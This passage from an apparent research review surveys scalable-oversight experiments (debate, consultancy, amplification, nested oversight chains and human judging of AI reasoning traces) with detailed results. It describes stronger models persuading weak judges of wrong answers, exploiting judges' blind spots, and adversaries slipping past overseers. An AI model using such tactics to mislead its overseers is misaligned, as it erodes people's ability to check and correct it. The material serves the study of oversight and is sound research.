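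Another possible cause is that the loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt, which was enough for the direct attempts but included only the opening of the long ones. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference when they extended the loss to 4,096 tokens and compared students after the same amount of training.

Their analysis of the teacher's scores comes closest to measuring its accuracy as a judge. For each attempt, they calculated how much the reference raised or lowered the teacher's probability of the student's tokens, relative to the student's own:

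shift = average over tokens of (log *p*_T − log *p*_S)

For each problem, they then subtracted the average shift for wrong attempts from the average shift for correct ones. A positive difference means the teacher favours correct attempts, and a negative difference means it favours wrong ones. When the teacher saw the complete trace, the difference was positive for direct attempts but negative for long ones.

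A larger difference on this measure, which is not a percentage of correct verdicts, doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher separates right from wrong more reliably, because fuller references produce larger shifts of every kind. The teacher's preference also changed as the student learned. On new attempts by students trained to answer directly, the difference was much smaller for five of the six references and kept most of its original value only with the complete trace.

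## Debate and consultancy experiments, in which stronger models choose what the judge sees

In the distillation experiments, researchers decided how much of a solution the teacher saw, but in debate and consultancy, stronger models arguing for a particular verdict decide what the judge sees. A judge may therefore be more accurate with a short text that contains the decisive evidence than with a long one that leaves it out.

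### How a consultancy and a debate work

Suppose a weaker judge with no knowledge of moments of inertia has to choose between two distances for the ball problem, the correct one and one that is 8 per cent too short. In a consultancy, the experimenters give a stronger model one of the distances to defend, without telling the judge whether it is correct. A consultant with the wrong distance might explain at length that energy is conserved and that the ball rolls without slipping, both true, and mention the factor of two thirds only in passing. The judge can ask questions, but if it can't tell which step is doubtful, it will probably ask about a sound one.

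In a debate, another copy of the stronger model argues for the other distance. After both debaters present their cases, the opponent can point out that two thirds is the factor for a hollow ball, while the problem describes a solid one. The judge can check the problem for the word "solid". It still has to decide which debater is right about the factors, but the objection has identified the step to examine.

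Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate because it can settle a question far too large for the judge to follow in full. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below some very large limit. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent names that half. The debaters then split that half in the same way. With a limit of about a billion, 30 splits lead to a single number, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. This works only if the opponent finds the false half every time.

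### Choosing pixels for a judge

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image classifier that had been trained on randomly chosen pixels and never saw the whole image. Two debaters did see it, and one claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels from the written part of the image, and the judge picked whichever claimed digit fitted those pixels better. The table gives the percentage of images on which the judge chose the true digit.

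| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

When the lying debater had to commit to one digit, the judge was far more accurate with four pixels from the debate than with six random ones, although the liar had chosen half of the four. Without that commitment, four debated pixels were as good as six random ones.

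When the dishonest debater commits to one wrong digit, the judge compares only two digits instead of choosing among ten. But the researchers played a separate game against each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any of them succeeded. The honest debater's advantage came from being able to pick pixels that refuted one particular lie.

These results give an early measure of how accuracy changes with the amount the judge sees, though with only two data points for each method. Going from four pixels to six raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points with random pixels and by 3.7 in the debate with a committed liar. The debate had fewer errors left to remove, so its smaller gain does not necessarily mean that accuracy was levelling off. The two extra pixels eliminated 22 per cent of the errors with random pixels and 25 per cent of those in the debate.

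The rules also let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

The forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a later version of Irving and colleagues' experiment that tested a consultant, which they had not done. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 square cells. On MNIST, the judge was right 60.6 per cent of the time with random cells and 99.2 per cent of the time when a helper chose the cells that best supported the digit a much stronger classifier identified from the full image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the helper's choices raised the judge's accuracy from 39.3 to 70.2 per cent, close to the stronger classifier's 70.9.

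In one set of tests, a consultant trying to win the judge's agreement could claim any class and show the four cells that made the judge most confident in that claim. When the judge had been trained only on random cells, the consultant's claims became 3 to 23 points less accurate, depending on the dataset, as it searched harder for persuasive cells. When an opponent chose half the cells, accuracy stayed roughly level.

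Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judges trained on the kind of evidence each protocol produced. On MNIST, a judge that saw only the cells reached 95.8 per cent with a consultant and at most 92.3 per cent with debaters. Debate may have helped the earlier judge mainly by stopping the consultant from exploiting the judge's blind spots. The judges are tiny classifiers, and even random cells usually favour the true class in such images, which is unlikely to be true of random lines from a book or a proof.

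### Reading tests with a hidden passage

Most debate experiments with text weaken the judge by hiding a passage from it. The debaters read a long story and argue over a comprehension question, and the judge sees only their arguments and the quotations they choose.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests, with people as both debaters and judges, and the results were discouraging. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) reported better results with skilled human debaters. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, but debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

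Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between models helped judges choose the right answer. They used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading test, and selected hard questions with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the most persuasive. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. The judges were either GPT-4-Turbo itself, without the story, or people.

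| What the judge had | Model judge correct (%) | Human judges correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Whole story | 92.5 | 89 (readers in an earlier study) |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. For the model judge, debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap in accuracy between having no help and having the whole story. For the human judges, debate seems to have closed nearly all of the gap, but the 89 per cent ceiling is probably too low, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

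Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, so the 22-point difference for the model judge didn't come from longer text. Half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, and their judges had no one to show them the evidence against it. The model judge's figures come from about 50 questions, so each has a margin of error of about 12 points, but debate also did better than consultancy on a larger set of 400.

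The length limit was necessary because model judges preferred longer arguments, even weaker ones. Adding text could also reduce accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that the model judge did best with only the quotations, worse with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Arguments made it easier for the debater on the wrong side to explain away what the story said. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because people find quotations alone hard to follow.

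Better selection helped judges in debates but harmed them in consultancies. Judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants did. Human judges usually got debates wrong because the case for the right answer was weak, often with badly chosen quotations. They most often got consultancies wrong because they failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

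Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. However, the judges' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. In debates without questions, judges gave 65 per cent of their verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. An evaluator could accept the confident verdicts and have someone read the full story to decide the rest.

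The judge in these experiments is weaker only because it hasn't read the story. Finding the right passage for this judge is different from explaining a derivation to a judge that can't follow it.

### Seeing both sides or hearing them reply

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge sees evidence for both answers, and each debater can reply to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated the effects of these two differences in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using questions about a passage hidden from the judge.

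With one consultant, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time. Combining its verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised this to 72 per cent, and debate raised it to 77. When the judge read both consultants' cases together, it did almost as well as in debate, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. So most of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing both cases, and the debaters' replies to each other added little.

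The replies might have contributed more if the models had been better at rebuttal. In a hidden-passage test, a good quotation already largely answers the other side, but a flaw in a long derivation may need a reply that points it out.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each, with two possible answers per question. In six sets, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth had questions about images. The other three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were three less capable models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro) and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

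On the questions with a hidden article, all four judges did best when they read the full article. Debate, in which they saw the debaters' selection from the article, came second for three of the judges, ahead of consultancy and of answering without the article. The fourth, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than with no help.

On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made Gemma 7B less accurate than answering alone, made GPT-3.5 more accurate (*p* = 0.037), and had no statistically significant effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, but that judge was as strong as the debaters. Judges that were weaker than the debaters but still reasonably capable therefore gained little or nothing from reading a stronger model's arguments. Debate did beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues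 for the wrong answer half the time.

Judges sometimes made mistakes even after seeing the decisive evidence. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Telling judges to reason before giving a verdict made no difference or lowered their accuracy, unlike in the experiment by Jayarao and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges relied on their own poorer reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better arguments.

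In practice, nobody would assign a model the wrong answer to defend, so Kenton and colleagues also studied "open" consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. It chose correctly on 88 per cent of the questions with an article, 84 per cent of the text questions without one and 71 per cent of the image questions. Judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong.

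Judges caught many more of the wrong choices in open debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, than in open consultancy, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Because most of the choices were right, open consultancy matched or beat open debate on overall accuracy in several comparisons.

### A critic for code and logic answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adapted debate to marking a single answer. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution, and the weaker judge labels it correct or incorrect. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acts as a critic, which reads the solution and decides for itself whether to agree. In consultancy, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its solution. Judges see the problem and the solution in every condition.

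The tasks were 976 programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, each with a single correct grid. The main score was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge can't do well by approving everything. F1 for "correct" is the harmonic mean of the share of "correct" verdicts that are right and the share of correct solutions that receive that verdict. F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way.

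The last column of the table shows the change in balanced accuracy when judges see the critic's opening statement as well as the solution, calculated from the reported changes in how often they accepted right and wrong solutions. The two columns before it show changes in macro-F1. All three are in points.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (%) | Debate compared with consultancy | Critic's opening compared with solution alone | Same, balanced accuracy |
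|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | +18.5 | +18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | +17.7 | +16.4 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | +14.0 | +12.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | +2.3 | +2.0 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. There were so few logic puzzles that the gains on them could be anywhere from about 6 to 26 points. For the other two judges, the experiment rules out a large benefit but might have missed a benefit smaller than three to five points.

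The critic corrected opposite faults in different judges. Qwen3.5-35B had approved too many faulty programs. With the critic's opening, its approval rate for them fell by 35 points, while its approval rate for sound programs barely changed. Opus 4.5 had been too strict, and with the critic its approval rate rose by 33 points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

#### Why two pairs failed

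Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better at labelling solutions than the judge is when the judge sees the solution alone, and only if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the failures. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and gained a great deal, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59 per cent of its problems and gained nothing.

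Both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful pairs. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the small Qwen pair. The researchers also reviewed a sample of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked something out for itself. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of verdicts with such signs fell from 82 per cent in consultancies to 31 per cent in debates. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67 to 53 per cent, and to 25 per cent when the judge read only the critic's opening. In the three successful pairs, the share was at least 78 per cent under every experimental condition.

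Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' June 2026 rewrite of their account, adds a mathematics task and describes success as depending on whether the judge reaches a minimum level of capability. That explanation also fits the original five pairs, since the successful ones were the most capable overall. The critics and judges came from the same model families, and the researchers acknowledge in the LessWrong discussion of that post that such a critic might miss the same errors as its judge.

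#### Four levels of access

For one pair, Elasky and colleagues report the judge's macro-F1 at four levels of access. They also repeated the judging with a larger model that was as strong as the debaters, and with a simpler prompt. The table shows the results for programs by Qwen3.5-122B.

| What the judge saw | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
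| Solution alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Solution and proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

The proposer's defence added little to the judges' scores, the critic's opening added a lot for the smaller judge, and the rest of the debate added nothing. All four versions of the judge levelled off at nearly the same score, although they had started up to 14 points apart. They were probably adopting the critic's verdict, since in each of the three successful pairs, judges that saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. If so, the score at which judges level off depends mainly on the critic, and a better critic would raise it even if the judge read no more text.

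The table also shows that the benefit of seeing more depends on how well the judge does without it. Under the original prompt, the critic's opening added 18.5 points for the smaller judge and 4.6 for the larger one. Part of the smaller judge's gain arose because that prompt handicapped it. The prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own check, which led it to reject sound programs. In some debates where the proposer and critic agreed, the judge overruled them both with an invented counterexample, often with arithmetic mistakes. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler prompt, so simplifying doesn't always help.

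Adding more text from the same kind of source did not help as a critic did. In a preliminary test, two consultants independently wrote and defended solutions. Qwen3.5-35B scored about the same with two consultants as with one (0.717 and 0.695), while Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.694 to 0.638. A second consultant did help in the self-play study, where it argued for the opposite answer.

#### When the labels are wrong

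Faulty labels can make debate look less effective than it is. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90 per cent of incorrect programs after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw the program alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to errors in the tasks and their tests. An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the tasks.

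One task was to produce a daily series that included both the start and end dates, which gives ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved them, so the benchmark counted the approvals as mistakes. The researchers chose other datasets for their main results partly for this reason.

### More rounds of debate

Several experiments varied the number of rounds, which is the closest test in this literature of lengthening the text without changing its form. In most of them, accuracy levelled off very early. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Kenton and colleagues cut both debate and consultancy from three turns to one and found no significant effect on accuracy.

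Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds. In debate, model judges were most accurate after one or two. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about level, while the weaker GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate. In consultancy, accuracy improved with more rounds because consultants with the wrong answer became less convincing. In the image experiments, revealing four cells over four turns instead of two lowered accuracy in almost every comparison. The post doesn't clearly explain why.

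Kovařík and Carey would predict an early plateau for debaters who lead with their strongest evidence. Later rounds then contain weaker points and repetition, which may confuse a weak judge, though a strong one can ignore them. The debaters may also have used the later rounds poorly, since most of these models had only been prompted to debate rather than trained. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models trained on debate might learn to use further rounds to attack what their opponent has just said.

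A judge that stops improving after one round may still be missing much of the useful evidence. In the reading test, the model judge reached 76 per cent accuracy with a debate and 92.5 per cent with the whole story, so the parts it never saw contained evidence that further rounds did not bring out. In that experiment and the one by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters also wrote private reasoning before each argument. No judge saw this reasoning, so we don't know whether it would have raised accuracy above the level where the arguments stopped helping.

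## Amplification and chains of overseers

In amplification, a weak overseer splits a hard question into smaller ones for a model to answer, so it has a say in what it reads, whereas in debate the stronger models choose what the judge reads. The overseer sees the model's replies but not the reasoning behind them, so it can be accurate only if the replies are right or it can tell when they are wrong.

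### How iterated amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the method for tasks that no person can do or judge well alone, such as designing a transit system. Training repeats four steps:

1. The overseer receives a question and asks the current model a fixed number of subquestions, one after another.
2. The model answers each subquestion.
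3. The overseer combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that final answer directly, without any subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the overseer can correctly answer only the questions it could answer alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the overseer can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next. A second model learns to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, to save the overseer's time.

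Suppose the ramp in the ball problem is half a metre high. The overseer might ask for the ball's speed at the table's edge and for the time it takes to fall, then multiply the two. If the model uses the moment of inertia of a hollow ball, it will answer 2.4 metres per second instead of 2.6, and nothing in that reply shows the mistake.

The speed question can also be split into subquestions during training. Its overseer might ask for the moment of inertia and see the reply "two thirds", which it could check against a textbook. The overseer of the original question never sees that exchange, because each overseer sees only its own question, its subquestions and the answers to them. An overseer may not even see the whole problem. Given a hundred-page design document, it would look up small parts as needed.

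### Results on algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program as the overseer. In one task, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the goal is to find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find the result of 40 applications, the program submitted two questions in turn: where the item would be after 20, and where the resulting item would be after 20 more.

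The model learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and needed about twice the computation per question. The program demonstrated its part only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. If an expert has to supply the examples, showing how to split questions could take far less work than answering them.

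Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting. The overseer and model together answered questions at one level a little less accurately than the model alone answered questions one level down, because several subanswers all had to be right.

The overseer could still catch some errors without seeing any reasoning. In a task to find the shortest route through a network, it asked the model for the first stop, then looked up whether that stop was next to the starting point. If it wasn't, the overseer returned a question mark instead of an answer. These look-ups were always correct, but a weak overseer of real research may have nothing so reliable to consult. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also don't show whether people can split up real questions. The experiments measured how well the model answered, so they give no direct evidence about how well an overseer scores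 answers.

### How errors compound

Small errors can add up quickly. Suppose a question has eight parts, and the overall answer is right only if all eight are right. Suppose also that the model answers each part correctly 95 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The overall answer is then right about 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸). If each part depends on eight smaller parts, each answered correctly 95 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 4 per cent (0.95⁶⁴).

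If the overseer can check one of the eight parts and always corrects it when it is wrong, the benefit depends on which part it checks. The table compares eight equally hard parts with a mix of seven easy parts (98 per cent correct) and one hard part (76 per cent correct).

| Part checked | Overall answer right, equal parts (%) | Overall answer right, one hard part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 66 |
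| One at random | 70 | 70 |
| The hard part | (no such part) | 87 |
| An easy part, because the model is overconfident about the hard one | (no such part) | 67 |

Checking the part the model is least confident about helps a great deal if the errors are concentrated there. If the model is confident where it is wrong, the overseer would do better to check a part at random. If all eight parts are equally hard, the overseer would have to check six to get the overall answer right 90 per cent of the time.

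A weak overseer will also miss some errors in the parts it checks. If it corrects only half of the hard part's errors, the 87 per cent falls to 76. Overall accuracy also depends on whether errors in different parts are independent. If a single misunderstanding made all eight parts wrong together, the overall answer would be right 95 per cent of the time. If no two errors occurred on the same question, it would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

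### Splitting questions in practice

In an early test with people, judges could find some errors from a single step of an argument. The research organisation Ought (2020) built short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant one step without the review or the other steps. Participants did no better than chance when they judged the main claim with no argument. They did better with arguments one or two levels deep, because they noticed implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

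*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested language models as judges that split up the evidence themselves. The judges could report that the evidence on a claim conflicted, but often chose a side anyway. When they had to break the evidence down first, they corrected 42 to 55 per cent of these mistakes, depending on the model.

Some judges also made new mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra stopped wrongly choosing a side on 17 claims but wrongly reported a conflict on 11 others, so it had mostly become more likely to report conflicts. Of the four judges, only gpt-oss-120b clearly got better at telling conflicting evidence from one-sided evidence. Two judges could identify the conflict when asked about it separately, which suggests that a judge may get the parts of a judgment right and still combine them badly.

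Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to amplification in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had been least confident and had the model split each into about nine subtasks. The model answered the subtasks and rated its confidence in each answer. People recruited online answered the fifth of subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

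Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on a test of factual search, 25 on the reading test QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. It did not change on three tests of detecting deception, and it fell by 41.7 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. These figures are rough, since GPQA Diamond contributed only about 15 questions.

People probably contributed little to the gain on QuALITY. The model passed them only 0.5 per cent of its subtasks there, so most of the improvement must have come from the model answering its own subquestions, unless people often changed answers it was confident about. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether participants could see the model's answers.

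*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, shows the risk of giving the overseer those answers. Gemini split each of 3,957 questions into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to people, splitting unresolved subtasks further if necessary. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time without this help and 64.5 per cent with it.

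The small overall gain hid a large loss where oversight matters most, on questions that Gemini had got wrong by itself. People's accuracy on these fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent, while their accuracy on questions Gemini had got right rose by 11.5 points. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans by AI agents (84.9 per cent, down from 89.7). On one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers instead of supplying missing ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't prove that the method caused the differences.

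None of these experiments compared overseers who saw only the answers to subquestions with overseers who also saw the reasoning behind them, so they can't show how much seeing that reasoning helps an overseer.

### When the parts are as hard as the whole

The main objection to amplification is that some tasks don't split into parts that a weak overseer can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a new AI agent is secretly scheming. One part of that task is deciding how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree about this as much as about the main question. A wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment.

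A model can also split a task into parts that can be checked but don't help answer the original question. When Xu and colleagues asked whether an AI system was being deceptive in a conversation, GPT-5-mini sometimes produced subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice. In those cases, no subtask covered whether the system was behaving suspiciously, so even perfect answers would not have helped. On the deception tests, the model's confidence in its overall answers predicted whether they were right no better than chance. If its confidence in subtasks is as uninformative, checking the subtask it is least confident about would be no better than choosing one at random.

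Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a question only has to help a little. If ten copies of a model working together do 10 per cent better than one, the model can learn from their joint answer, and the next round starts from a better model. They point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite conflicting interests and office politics, which copies of one model would not have. The trained model also doesn't have to solve problems in pieces, because it learns only the final answers and may find a better way to reach them.

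*Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts that splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and calls it an open question how often this is true of alignment research. But splitting may reduce accuracy even when each part is easier to judge. An overseer that judges a whole question correctly 70 per cent of the time would do worse by splitting it into the eight parts of the earlier example, even though it would judge each part correctly 95 per cent of the time.

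The reply is stronger when the parts are separate pieces of evidence and the answer doesn't depend on all of them being right. If seven independent considerations each favour the better of two transit designs 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them will favour it about 87 per cent of the time. Splitting is therefore more promising for comparing transit designs than for the ball problem, where one wrong constant makes the answer wrong.

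### Chains of overseers

Amplification can also produce the overseer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a scheme in which a person who can consult a model also inspects that model as it changes during training. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of chain, called nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. The stronger model then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

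To estimate how well such a chain would work, they treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary. They gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary has about a 9 per cent chance. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general capability *g*, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. They expected skill at the game, *E*, to follow a line with two flat parts:

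- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is below *g*₁, because the model is not capable enough to play.
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂, where each extra point of capability adds α points of skill.
- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is above *g*₂, because the model already plays as well as anyone can.

In a simple counting game, the ratings showed all three parts of the fitted line. For the oversight games, the paper used a simpler line wherever the data did not justify both flat parts.

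In their three-round debate game, more capable judges did better on questions about common misconceptions, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, capability made little difference for judges or debaters. This is encouraging for oversight, although each set had only 20 questions. The most capable model was also a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and much stronger debaters might be harder to judge.

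Where these curves flatten, a more capable judge does no better with the same kind of transcript. The curves don't show whether a judge would do better if it saw more. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, likewise found that larger GPT-5.6 models were generally better judges but the improvement levelled off. The best judge was within 3.3 percentage points of people at telling whether an agent had completed its subgoals, so there was little room left to improve.

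A chain succeeds only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues multiplied together each step's chance of success. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable adversary, and both sides gain one point of skill for each point of capability. If the model it oversees is 500 points more capable, the overseer starts 300 points behind.

| Steps in the chain | Chance of success at each step (%) | Chance that the whole chain succeeds (%) |
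|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 43 | 18 |
| 3 | 55 | 16 |

Adding a step narrows each gap but adds another point where the chain can fail. Two steps work best here, but one would be best if the overseer had no advantage over an equally capable adversary.

Debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7 per cent at a capability gap of 400 points. Elasky and colleagues note that this was the highest of the four games tested, but a judge who picks a side at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other three. The researchers also measured only single steps and assumed that these were independent. In a real chain, a flawed model that gets past the first overseer becomes the next overseer, so one missed error could make every later step less reliable.

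## Studies of human readers

Most of the judges so far have been models. Researchers have tested people in two ways, by having them mark a finished AI answer as right or wrong or solve a problem with an AI's help. Only the marking task directly measures how accurately they judge.

### Marking a finished answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to mark DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the science but rarely solve the problems. Each person marked eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

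About 25 people saw each of five versions. One version showed only the answer. The others also showed a summary of R1's reasoning trace, the full trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
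|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.531 | 0.16 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.575 | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.605 | 0.57 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.580 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.604 | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full reasoning trace accepted correct answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers no more often. Of the answers they accepted, 41.9 per cent were wrong, compared with 47.3 per cent for the answer-only group. These figures fit poorly with the conclusion Palod and colleagues draw, which is that traces persuade people without informing them because they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct.

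The study doesn't establish that traces help, either. With roughly 200 verdicts per version, the seven-point rise in balanced accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points. Chance could easily explain why accuracy rises with disclosure across the first three rows.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. On problems they said they couldn't solve, 47 per cent of verdicts were correct with the answer alone, 57 per cent with the summary and 59 per cent with the trace. On the few problems they said they already knew, they did best with the answer alone (80 per cent, against 64 with the trace). This would fit the idea that reasoning mainly helps judges who can't work out the answer themselves, though these groups are even smaller.

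Participants also said whether each trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they said yes, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they said no, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. These rates imply that about 45 per cent of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with about 56 per cent of those with "unhelpful" ones. A trace that seemed helpful was therefore weak evidence that the answer was right, but participants treated it as strong evidence, much as the weak model judges did with fluent reasoning.

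### Solving problems with an AI's help

Fernandes and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 559 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and had to consult a chatbot at least once on each. The researchers chose questions on which the chatbot was right exactly half the time. They expected any form of reasoning to improve people's scores.

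| | Answer alone | Summary beside the answer | Full trace before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions people got right (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions they thought they got right | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| AUROC of confidence in their own answers | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |

The summaries raised trust but not scores. The comparison is fair because both conditions used GPT-5 as the chatbot. The difference in scores has a margin of error of about ±0.3 questions, so the summaries could have raised scores by at most a quarter of a question.

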